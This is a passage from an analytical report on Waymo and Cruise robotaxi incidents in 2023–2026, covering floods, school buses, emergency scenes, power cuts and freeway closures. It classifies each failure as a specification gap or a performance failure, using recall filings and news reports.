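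Waymo's remedies give some further support, since the filings for the pickup, the pole and the gates mention no new operating limit, such as a ban on alleys or gated roads. But the remedy test is inconclusive, because two of the filings give almost no detail about what the software update changed, and Waymo also changed the map after the pole crash.

Both failures could instead be seen as gaps at the component level. The training data for Waymo's prediction model may have had few or no pickups towed at an angle, which would count as a missing requirement for the model. A fixed low score for every pole would likewise have been a mistake in the component's specification.

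If this reasoning were applied to the whole vehicle, however, almost any error by a learned component would count as a specification gap, because its developers could always have collected more relevant data. It was already clear that a robotaxi should not hit a pickup or a pole, so the collisions are better classified as performance failures of the vehicle, possibly caused by wrong assumptions inside its components. This classification is less certain for the pole because the origin of its score is unknown.

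### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph speed limit. It slowed down and kept going. The water swept the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio (2026).

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company says that one of its cars "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." It describes the defect more generally, saying that on faster roads the software might slow for such water but not stop.

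The software recognized this hazard better than it had the pole, since it identified both the water and the possibility that the car could not get through. The car needed a different response, because slowing down without stopping still takes it into water that may be too deep.

Under the coverage test, the requirements were probably missing a response. Waymo had provided for flooded lanes, since its software could identify one and slowed down, but there is no sign of a requirement to stop on faster roads. The compliance test supports the same conclusion, because a car that only had to detect the water and slow down would still have ended up in the creek.

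The software might instead have been required to stop the car and failed to do so. A car braking at 3 m/s² from 40 mph needs about 53 metres to stop, so late detection could have made a gentle stop impossible. Waymo does not report the detection distance, but it describes a car that proceeded through a hazard it had detected, and it does not mention a failed attempt to stop. A missing response therefore remains the more likely explanation.

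The restriction to faster roads suggests that the software may already have stopped for floods on slower ones. Waymo does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that stopping in a fast lane risks a rear-end collision, while most puddles are harmless. Slowing down would then have been a compromise between avoiding deep water and avoiding an unnecessary stop. This would not be a rule conflict as defined earlier, because avoiding impassable water should take priority. Waymo does mention misplaced priorities in its later recall over freeway construction, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

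Waymo had a warning about two weeks earlier, when another of its empty cars became stranded in San Antonio floodwater, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo to resume service in San Antonio after two flooding incidents*. Waymo's chronology in the recall filing begins on 20 April and leaves this incident out.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain as an interim remedy. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with an elevated flood risk. Under the remedy test, this change is weak evidence that the requirements lacked a limit.

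In its letter of 11 May 2026, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended filing. There was no clear public sign of a final remedy by late November 2026.

### Floods after the recall

The interim limit soon proved inadequate. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road. Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service issued a flood alert and before the company's other triggers could take effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

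The restriction had depended on recognizing the flood risk in time. It might have worked in San Antonio, where two flash flood warnings were in effect on the day of the incident, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. In Atlanta, the water arrived before the risk was recognized. A burst water main would give even less notice, and Waymo did not answer when a reporter asked how its cars would respond to one, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

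The newspaper's videographer, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in another Waymo car that got stuck three times on one trip. She said it drove into one flooded road at normal speed and later, under a bridge, chose the lane with more water while other cars got through on the left. If she is right about the speed, the software may have failed to recognise the water or judge its depth, which would be a performance failure unlike the one in San Antonio. Waymo said only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery and "a handful" of others were temporarily delayed.

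Waymo suspended service in six US cities after that week's storms, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). It resumed service in Atlanta the following week.

In San Francisco on 18 November, at least one Waymo robotaxi had the opposite problem when it stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that the city's mayor counted at least five stuck Waymo cars. One passenger said remote staff tried and failed for half an hour before getting her car into the right-hand lane.

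The Oak Street car stayed out of the water, as the San Antonio car should have, but it stopped in a bad place. A requirement to stop for floods also needs to cover where the car should wait, when it should turn around, and whether it may follow other vehicles through a shallower lane. The public reports do not show whether Waymo had specified any of this.

Waymo paused its Bay Area service that day. On 23 November it paused again at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Pausing the service keeps cars out of floods the company can foresee, but the cars still need their own safe response to a flood like Atlanta's.

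## School buses and a conflict between two driving rules

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began driving past stopped school buses more often, although Waymo had designed them to stop. The software already had two rules that applied to this situation, but an update to another part of the software brought them into conflict. In the San Antonio flood, by contrast, the software probably lacked a response.

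All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus), according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

### How the rules came into conflict

Waymo describes the sequence in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

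1. The car meets a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stops or slows down to stop.
2. A separate feature is there to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses.
3. The software decides that the car may be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The software ranks getting out of the way above staying still, so the car drives on before the bus has turned off its lights or retracted its arm.

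The rule about priority vehicles makes sense on its own, because a bus pulling away from the kerb needs room and a robotaxi waiting in its path can hold up a whole street. The feature existed before the problem, which Waymo says appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025 and deployed broadly in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and the new predictions sometimes caused it to classify the robotaxi as being in the way.

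The expected number of conflicts is N × p, where N is the number of stopped school buses the fleet meets and p is the probability that, at a given bus, the software decides the car is blocking a priority vehicle. While p was close to zero, the wrong ranking in step 4 had no visible effect. The August release raised p, apparently without changing either rule.

Waymo doesn't disclose whether the new predictions were less accurate than the old ones, and they may have been more accurate. The driver of a bus that has nearly finished loading intends to drive on, and a car facing the bus on a narrow street may be in its way. Software that detected this intention earlier would have triggered the conflict between the two rules more often.

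Ordinary tests could easily have missed the problem. A test of the predictions alone might have shown an improvement, and a test of the stopping rule would have passed if it ended when the car stopped. To catch the problem, a test had to run until the bus retracted its arm and be repeated many times. If the car wrongly drove on at one bus in 1,000, a team staging 100 encounters would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures (0.999^100). Waymo doesn't describe how it tested the August release.

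Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, those miles did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses.

### Was the specification at fault?

Waymo changed the software so that it no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying still for a school bus with active signals. This remedy changed what the car must do, and the filings on the towed pickup and the utility pole never clearly described a change of that kind. Under the compliance test, the fault also lies in the requirements, because a car that followed both rules with the old ranking would have driven past the bus.

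This could still be called a performance failure in prediction, because a bus with its stop arm out usually stays stopped, and software that predicted this would not have decided that the car was blocking it. But some predictions will always be wrong, and this one would have done no harm if the software had ranked staying still above making way for the bus.

Another objection is that this was too easy to fix to be a true rule conflict, in which no fixed ranking of the two rules is right in every situation. When the bus is the only priority vehicle present, the car should stay where it is. The ranking works less well if an ambulance comes up behind the stopped car, because the car should then probably pull aside without passing the bus, and neither rule describes that. Most of the incidents were presumably the simpler kind, in which the requirements contained two sensible rules but ranked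 them wrongly. In June 2026, Waymo reported a similar ranking error to NHTSA, involving freeway construction zones.

Koopman would expect a system that uses end-to-end machine learning to have trouble with rare situations that have their own driving rules, such as a stop sign on a bus, which means something different from one on a post. He doesn't claim that this caused the incidents. In its filing, Waymo instead points to a feature that it had deliberately included and that reacted badly to new predictions.

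### Why the counts differ

The first event that Waymo traces to the conflict was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta pulled out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of a school bus and along its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA opened investigation PE25013 into the Atlanta case on 17 October, after a media report. Neither document states whether the two events are the same.

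Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in illegal passes. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal release schedule, and it installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. A week later an NHTSA official asked whether Waymo planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 2 December Waymo decided to issue a recall, and on 10 December it filed one for 3,067 driving systems. It reported no collisions.

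The public counts of incidents look inconsistent because they cover different things.

| Count | What it covers | Up to |
|---|---|---|
| 12 citations | Citations Waymo attributes to the rule conflict | 14 November 2025 |
| 19 incidents | Illegal passes listed by the Austin school district that school year | 20 November 2025 |
| 23 incidents | The Austin district's later total | Late January 2026 |
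| 6 incidents | Illegal passes reported by Atlanta's public schools since May 2025 | Early December 2025 |
| 9 incidents | The Atlanta schools' later total | Late January 2026 |

The January totals come from *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Waymo's figure is the narrowest because it leaves out passes that had another cause and passes that brought no citation, such as the one on 22 September. The Austin district counted every illegal pass, whatever the cause. Austin's buses have cameras, but Koopman notes that Atlanta's reports depend on someone seeing the robotaxi pass illegally, so Atlanta's total is probably too low.

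The gap between the Austin and Waymo figures suggests that the rule conflict was not the only cause. The Austin district told CBS News that Waymo had received 20 citations there by 1 December. Even if all 12 citations in Waymo's filing came from Austin, the filing leaves at least eight unexplained. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) starts Atlanta's count in May. If a Waymo car first passed a stopped school bus there that month, the August release cannot have caused it.

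### A remote assistant's wrong answer

One incident after the fix had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a five-lane undivided road in Austin to pick up children, with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out.

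The car responded correctly until the assistant answered, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car was trying to get out of the bus's way. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates the agency's findings, because the report is preliminary and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

The requirements may also have had a gap, because one mistaken answer from the remote assistant was enough to send the car past two extended stop arms. The NTSB doesn't report whether the car's software had recognised the arms. If it had, a requirement to stay stopped when the software and the assistant disagree would have prevented the pass. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had already asked Waymo to explain the criteria for remote assistance to let a car pass a stopped school bus.

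### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA is examining whether the 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It wrote in the opening document that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

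NHTSA has not published the total. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the document marks the manufacturer's count and the overall count as confidential, and separately lists eight citations from the Austin district. It's unclear why the document lists eight when the district had counted 23 incidents by January.

The school districts' figures alone do not show that most incidents happened after the fix. Austin and Atlanta had reported a total of 26 incidents by early December 2025 and only six more by late January. NHTSA is therefore probably counting incidents that the districts did not list or that happened later. In December, it asked Waymo for internal field reports as well as citations, and it defined the behaviour broadly enough to include passing a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm.

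The fix could have cut the weekly rate of incidents considerably even if most of them happened after it. The August release had been in wide use for about nine weeks when Waymo finished installing the fix, and almost a year then passed before the query. Even without the summer holidays, the later period was several times as long. To measure any change, NHTSA would need to compare the number of incidents with the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period.

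The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. This is consistent with NHTSA's finding, since most of the later incidents could have happened before April. The NTSB took up one such pass in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). But the period without citations includes the summer holidays, and a car that passes a bus with no camera may never get a citation. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* adds that Waymo promised to answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies can keep updating.

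### Why the incidents continued

The evidence best supports a second cause for at least some of the later incidents. The remote assistant's error is a documented example, and correcting the ranking of the two rules could not have prevented it. Waymo's fix also included other, unspecified improvements around school buses, so the company seems to have known of further weaknesses by November 2025.

The fix may have been incomplete. The new ranking can keep the car still only if the software recognises that the bus's signals are active, which an obscured stop arm might prevent. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that, according to the Austin district, at least five of its 19 incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the software. But the district sent its list only three days after Waymo finished the installation, so some of those cars may still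 have been running the old version. Koopman counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone outside the company can know when a problem is solved.

Some incidents may also remain no matter how good the software becomes. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If the fleet met 3,000 stopped school buses a week and wrongly passed one in 10,000, it would still commit a violation about every three weeks. Such a rate would be a performance failure, but it cannot explain the January incident, which had a specific cause that Waymo could address by changing how it uses the assistants' answers.

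While the cause was still uncertain, Waymo could have kept its cars away from the buses. The Austin district asked it to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when children use the buses. The district says Waymo refused. By contrast, Waymo responded to the San Antonio flood incident the same day by restricting where its cars could drive. Koopman suggests less drastic measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

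### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo defends its cars by comparing them with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November updates had brought the cars to "a level better than human drivers" (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025). Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's internal safety board also looked at how often people illegally pass school buses. The company has not published the rates behind the comparison.

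Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. School Bus Fleet reports thousands of stop-arm violations in Austin that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Waymo's 23 violations would be at most about 1% of the total, but its cars are also a small part of Austin's traffic.

Koopman reaches the opposite conclusion, estimating that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. He calls this a "back-of-the-envelope analysis" and doesn't show the calculation in the article. He adds that a person who committed dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence. That comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because its fleet was driving about two million miles a week, far more than any person could. But a single error in the cars' shared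 software can cause violations across the whole fleet. Austin's cameras also seem to change people's behaviour, since Koopman reports that only 2% of drivers caught on camera offend again.

A fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers would use the number of illegal passes per stopped school bus encountered on the same roads. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but no answer is public. A lower rate than that of human drivers would support Waymo's claim about safety, but it would not make any individual pass legal.

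## Emergency scenes, police hand signals and dark traffic lights

US school buses all signal traffic to stop in much the same way, so Waymo could write a rule for them. At a fire, a shooting or a junction without power, whoever is there suspends the ordinary rules of the road, and the method differs each time. A police officer might raise a palm, a firefighter might lay a hose across two lanes, or someone might tie tape between two lamp posts.

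### Orders without a fixed form

As with the officer at the red light, the software has to judge who is giving the order, which lane it applies to and when it ends. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a robotaxi should do if a police detour leads onto a highway where the car isn't allowed to go. That could be a real conflict between rules, because whether the car should obey the officer or stay within its operational design domain depends on what the officer is sending traffic away from.

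Hoses, tape and parked fire engines are harder still to interpret, because the vehicle has to infer the instruction without a gesture from anyone. In Tesla's crashes with parked emergency vehicles, the driver assistance system mainly needed to brake. A robotaxi also has to work out that a fire engine parked across a street may mean the street is closed, even if there is room to squeeze past.

Driving software usually stops the car when it cannot determine how to proceed, but at an emergency scene a stopped car may block an ambulance. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, an empty Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, according to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*. The ambulance had to take another route, and a police officer drove the car into a garage. Over the next twenty minutes or so, firefighters reported up to five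 more Waymo cars obstructing the emergency corridor. In *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, DeLatte (2026) reported from body camera video that a deputy constable in Dallas had to drive away an empty Waymo car that was blocking crews after a fatal gas explosion.

Neither account explains why the cars stopped where they did, so the cause is "unknown". Waymo already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, the same one that went wrong around school buses. The feature may have failed to recognise the situation, or a rule to stay put when unsure may have overridden it. It isn't clear that making way should always take priority, since a car that moves at a fire may drive over a hose or towards the firefighters.

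### San Francisco in 2023

In August 2023, as California was deciding whether to let Cruise and Waymo run paid driverless service across San Francisco at all hours, the city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said her department had logged 55 incidents that year in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Crews described cars that drove through caution tape towards fallen power lines, stopped on a fire hose, or blocked a fire station's driveway.

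The log is good evidence that the problem kept recurring in several forms. It is weaker evidence of how much time crews lost, because a car can be in the way without delaying anyone, and a count of complaints leaves out the scenes that robotaxis passed without trouble. The companies and the city argued over how much the cars had delayed crews. In the best-known dispute, the fire department wrote in its records that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance on 14 August. The patient later died. Cruise replied that one of its cars had left promptly and that the ambulance had room to pass the other.

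Three nights later, a Cruise robotaxi carrying a passenger entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The passenger was injured, though not severely. Cruise said that buildings hid the engine until late, and that the robotaxi identified it almost as soon as it came into view. But the engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light, which made its path harder to predict, and the robotaxi braked too late. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its driverless fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed.

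Drivers must yield to a siren even on a green light, and Cruise almost certainly required its cars to do so. The crash was a performance failure against that requirement. Cruise didn't publish its requirements, so it is unclear whether it also required its cars to slow down at a junction when they detected a siren but couldn't locate its source. If it didn't, a car could have met every requirement and still reached the junction too fast. This part therefore also has to stay "unknown".

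### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had a rule for dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Sometimes a car sent remote assistance a request to confirm its choice before crossing. With so many traffic lights out at once, these requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited for replies on streets that were already jammed.

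A small change in the number of requests can make a large difference to the wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. If the fleet sends 15 a minute, hardly any queue forms. If it sends 25, the queue grows by five a minute:

queue after *t* minutes = (25 − 20) × *t*

After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Waymo says the procedure had worked during smaller outages. That may well be true, but by this arithmetic, repeated success below capacity does not show how long the waits become above it.

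The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) notes that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so somebody might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment and his Uber driver had to swerve through them to reach him.

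City records contain more detail on the consequences. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, gives these figures:

- Robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times.
- People had to remove about 60 cars from the road by hand.
- One robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another cost a crew several minutes on its way to the substation fire behind the power cut.
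- Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line.

Dividing the 1,600 stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because one car may account for several stops and some stops may have happened away from dark signals. The figures do show that Waymo's phrase "response delays contributing to congestion" is a mild description of the day.

Waymo says it paused the service once officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. GSMinfo says the mayor, Daniel Lurie, couldn't reach the company at first, then asked its co-chief executive to stop the service. The service resumed on Sunday evening, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025).

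On the coverage test, the requirements addressed one dark signal but apparently not a whole district of them. The compliance test gives a clearer result. Even if every car had stopped at each dark signal, asked for confirmation when unsure and waited for the reply, as Waymo intended, the queue would still have formed, because the procedure assumed that an assistant would answer quickly. This specification gap was a wrong assumption in the requirements for the fleet, so a test of one car at one junction would have passed.

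Waymo's remedy fits this reading. The company said it had introduced the confirmation procedure as a precaution early in its deployment and was now revising it to match the size of its service. It also began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively".

The cars needed a rule for what to do when none of Waymo's assistants answered, because no staffing level covers every emergency. This would be true even if Waymo had a sound requirement, such as answering within 30 seconds, and hired too few people to meet it. Crossing more decisively would not have been right at every dark junction, because police officers were directing traffic by hand at some of them. There, the cars had to follow the officers instead of the four-way-stop rule.

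### Recall 26E087 and the hidden officer

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi came to a junction where officers were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car site's summary of the recall filing, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, and cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

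A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA in May very probably describes the same collision. The copy in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026) omits the day, but the month and the main events match. The car was in Austin, inside its operational design domain, and travelling at 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, but both vehicles needed towing.

| | Crash report, May 2026 | Recall filing, November 2026, as AutoSpies summarises it |
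|---|---|---|
| Why the robotaxi stopped | No reason given | An officer waved it to a stop |
| Why it moved again | Cross traffic had cleared | It had lost sight of the officer, and the junction looked clear |
| What the other driver did | Entered the junction as an officer directed | Came out from behind a large obstruction |

Anyone classifying crashes from the May report alone would probably have recorded a failure to yield at a junction. An order to stop was still in force when the car moved, which points to a specification gap, but this fact appears only in the later account.

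A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing truck assumes that the order still stands. A requirement with the same effect, again with an invented number, might read:

> An officer's signal to stop remains in force until an officer signals the vehicle's lane to proceed. If the vehicle has seen no officer for 30 seconds, it shall stay where it is and request remote assistance.

Two officers and a van are enough to test this requirement, but it is still incomplete. Under it, the car would keep waiting and asking for help after the officers had left and the traffic lights had come back on. The earlier example of a requirement, for an officer who waves a car through a red light, also didn't specify how long a signal lasts, a weakness that Waymo's software seems to have had too.

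Under the coverage test, Waymo evidently had some requirement to obey officers, because the car stopped when told to, but the requirement seems not to have specified how long to obey. Under the compliance test, a car required to follow only the signals it could currently see, and otherwise to proceed when the way was clear, would have done what this one did.

Alternatively, Waymo may already have required its cars to stay stopped until an officer released them, and the software lost track of the order. That would be a performance failure, and driving software had lost vital information before, in the Uber and Cruise crashes. Public descriptions of the recall are too brief to rule this out. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes cars that "failed to stay stopped for police hand signals", which fits either explanation. A missing requirement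 is slightly more likely, because the car acted as though the order had expired and went back to waiting for a gap, as it normally would.

The remedy test doesn't help much because Waymo hasn't explained publicly what its software update changed. The company began sending out the update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and completed it on 6 November. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, it filed the recall on 19 November, together with a second one about freeway lanes. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. A Waymo spokesperson told Engadget (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*) that both recalls were voluntary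 and "standard steps" in its approach to safety.

### What regulators now require

California's newer rules mostly avoid the problem of interpreting a scene. According to Centrum.cz, since 1 July 2026 companies have had 30 seconds to respond to emergency responders and two minutes to remove their vehicles from an area that officials order closed to them (a geofence). Both are requirements in the strict sense because a test team can time them.

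Geofences would have helped in the power cut, when the dispatchers' 31 calls to Waymo averaged more than five minutes each. With a geofence, the car also doesn't have to work out what a hose or strip of tape means, because a person has already decided that the street is closed. San Francisco also uses geofences for large events, according to GSMinfo.

Under these rules, a geofence takes effect only after someone orders it, and a robotaxi may reach a fire before then, at the same time as the first fire engine. Two minutes is also a long time for a fire crew to wait for a car to leave, and a car hemmed in by other stopped cars can't leave at all. A company is most likely to miss the 30-second limit in a citywide emergency, when many agencies call at once, unless it has planned its staffing for one.

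California also gave its police a way to record violations by driverless cars. According to San Francisco's earlier police policy, the usual procedure for traffic tickets didn't work for these cars. An officer can now write a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone could have been hurt. The notice carries no fine, but the DMV can restrict the service or suspend a permit in response. The notices could be more useful for classifying these incidents than the fire department's 2023 log, since each records the time, the place and the rule the car broke.

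Texas instead makes the vehicle's owner or permit holder legally responsible for its traffic violations while the automated system is driving. The rule doesn't specify what the car should do when an officer moves out of view behind a truck.

Moon's *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026) reports that the federal agency told robotaxi companies in July 2026 that it had found a "pattern of driverless AVs" interfering with first responders, and demanded a solution. It wanted changes by the end of that month, according to Newsradio WOOD 1300's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). The demand sets a goal but doesn't specify the behaviour that would meet it, so the companies still have to write the requirements.

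Meanwhile, responders have adapted to the cars. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 responders by the end of 2025, and Austin's officers have learned to knock on the window of an empty robotaxi so that it contacts support. This works, but it takes an officer away from the emergency. AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* reports that an empty Waymo car and an Austin fire engine still ended up facing each other at a hotel driveway on 14 September 2026, six weeks after NHTSA's deadline, and that a human supervisor had to step in.

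## Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

Road crews also suspend the ordinary traffic rules, but they plan many closures in advance and mark them with cones, signs and barriers. Robotaxis have still driven into closed roads. In August 2023, a driverless Cruise car got stuck in freshly poured concrete on a San Francisco street. The cause is "unknown" without Cruise's requirements, since the software may have failed to recognise the closure or may have had no requirement about a surface that looks like a road but cannot support a car.

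More is known about Waymo's freeway incidents, because the company's recall filings describe what the cars did and partly explain why. Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In 2026, its cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times.

| Date in 2026 | Cars | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix |
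| 19 April | 5 | Drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones |

### Thirteen entries on three days

In NHTSA's recall report 26E035, Waymo says the six Phoenix cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs and drove into pre-planned construction zones. Its field safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. Waymo doesn't report whether the restriction applied outside Phoenix or when it ended. On 18 May, seven Bay Area cars drove between the cones that closed off the adjacent lane. Waymo then restricted freeway driving again while it looked for the causes.

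Elliot Slade, a passenger travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco that month, described one such ride in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He said the car sped up as the lanes merged, despite construction signs and flashing lights. Police chased it, and it eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

Because the 13 entries happened on only three days, they probably involved far fewer than 13 closures. Waymo doesn't report how many cars entered the same one. If several did, the pattern resembles the case of the two Waymo cars that hit the same towed pickup, and the fleet may need a requirement that Waymo route other cars away from a closed road once one car has entered it. The filing doesn't show whether Waymo had such a requirement in April.

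### Two causes joined by "and/or"

Waymo says the defect arose because the software wrongly prioritised avoiding "other freeway hazards", did not recognise the construction zone, or both. It left the form's separate field for the cause blank and doesn't break down the seven Bay Area entries by cause. For the Phoenix entries, it mentions only the failure to recognise the signs. Jacobs suggests in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* that misplaced priorities also explain why the cars entered closed ramps, but the filing doesn't support that.

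The cars were almost certainly required to stay out of closed roads, so a failure to recognise the zone would be a performance failure. The Phoenix entries may also have involved a gap in the requirements for the fleet. Those closures were planned in advance, so Waymo could have kept its cars off the ramps without relying on them to recognise the signs. Its remedy included operational changes to better identify planned construction zones, which suggests its earlier process was weak or incomplete.

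The misplaced priorities are a specification gap. Waymo doesn't name the "other freeway hazards", but one could be a truck drifting towards the robotaxi where lanes merge, when the only free space is between the cones. If the software ranks avoiding the truck above staying out of the closed lane, the car can enter that lane and still meet its developers' requirements.

This is closer to a true conflict between rules than the school bus case, where staying still should usually have taken priority. A car about to be hit by a truck should probably swerve into a closed lane if it is empty, but not if people are working there, so neither avoiding the collision nor staying out of closed lanes should always take priority.

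The two causes can also combine. Suppose that the software compares the costs of possible paths, as in the simplified planner used to explain the utility pole crash, and that it allows for uncertainty about the closure:

expected cost of entering = probability that the lane is closed × penalty for entering a closed lane

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the penalty is 20 for staying next to the truck and 10 for entering a closed lane. The car will enter the lane even if it puts the probability of a closure at 100%. If engineers raise the closed-lane penalty to 200, the car will stay out in that case. But if it puts the probability at only 5%, the expected penalty for entering is 10, below the 20 for staying, so the car will still enter even though a closed lane now carries the higher penalty.

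Waymo hasn't published its planning method, so this is only one way the causes could interact. Correcting the priorities might not be enough, because entries that look like ranking errors could continue if the software's reading of the cones is still uncertain.

### The June remedy

Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June and applied it to 3,871 driving systems, all of the fifth generation and capable of driverless freeway operation. In the version of the filing dated 17 June, published by NHTSA, Waymo only outlined a remedy. The version of 2 July lists the changes:

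- better recognition of freeway construction zones
- a higher priority for construction zones relative to other freeway hazards
- a lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone
- a better response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in such a zone
- operational changes to keep cars out of planned construction zones
- more ability for remote assistance to help a car that has entered one

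The list addresses both stated causes, so the remedy test supports a mixed classification. The lower speed may point to another gap, because the software may previously have had no requirement to slow down when it detected that the car might be inside a construction zone. Without that requirement, a car could have detected its mistake and continued at freeway speed. Waymo might instead have adjusted an existing rule.

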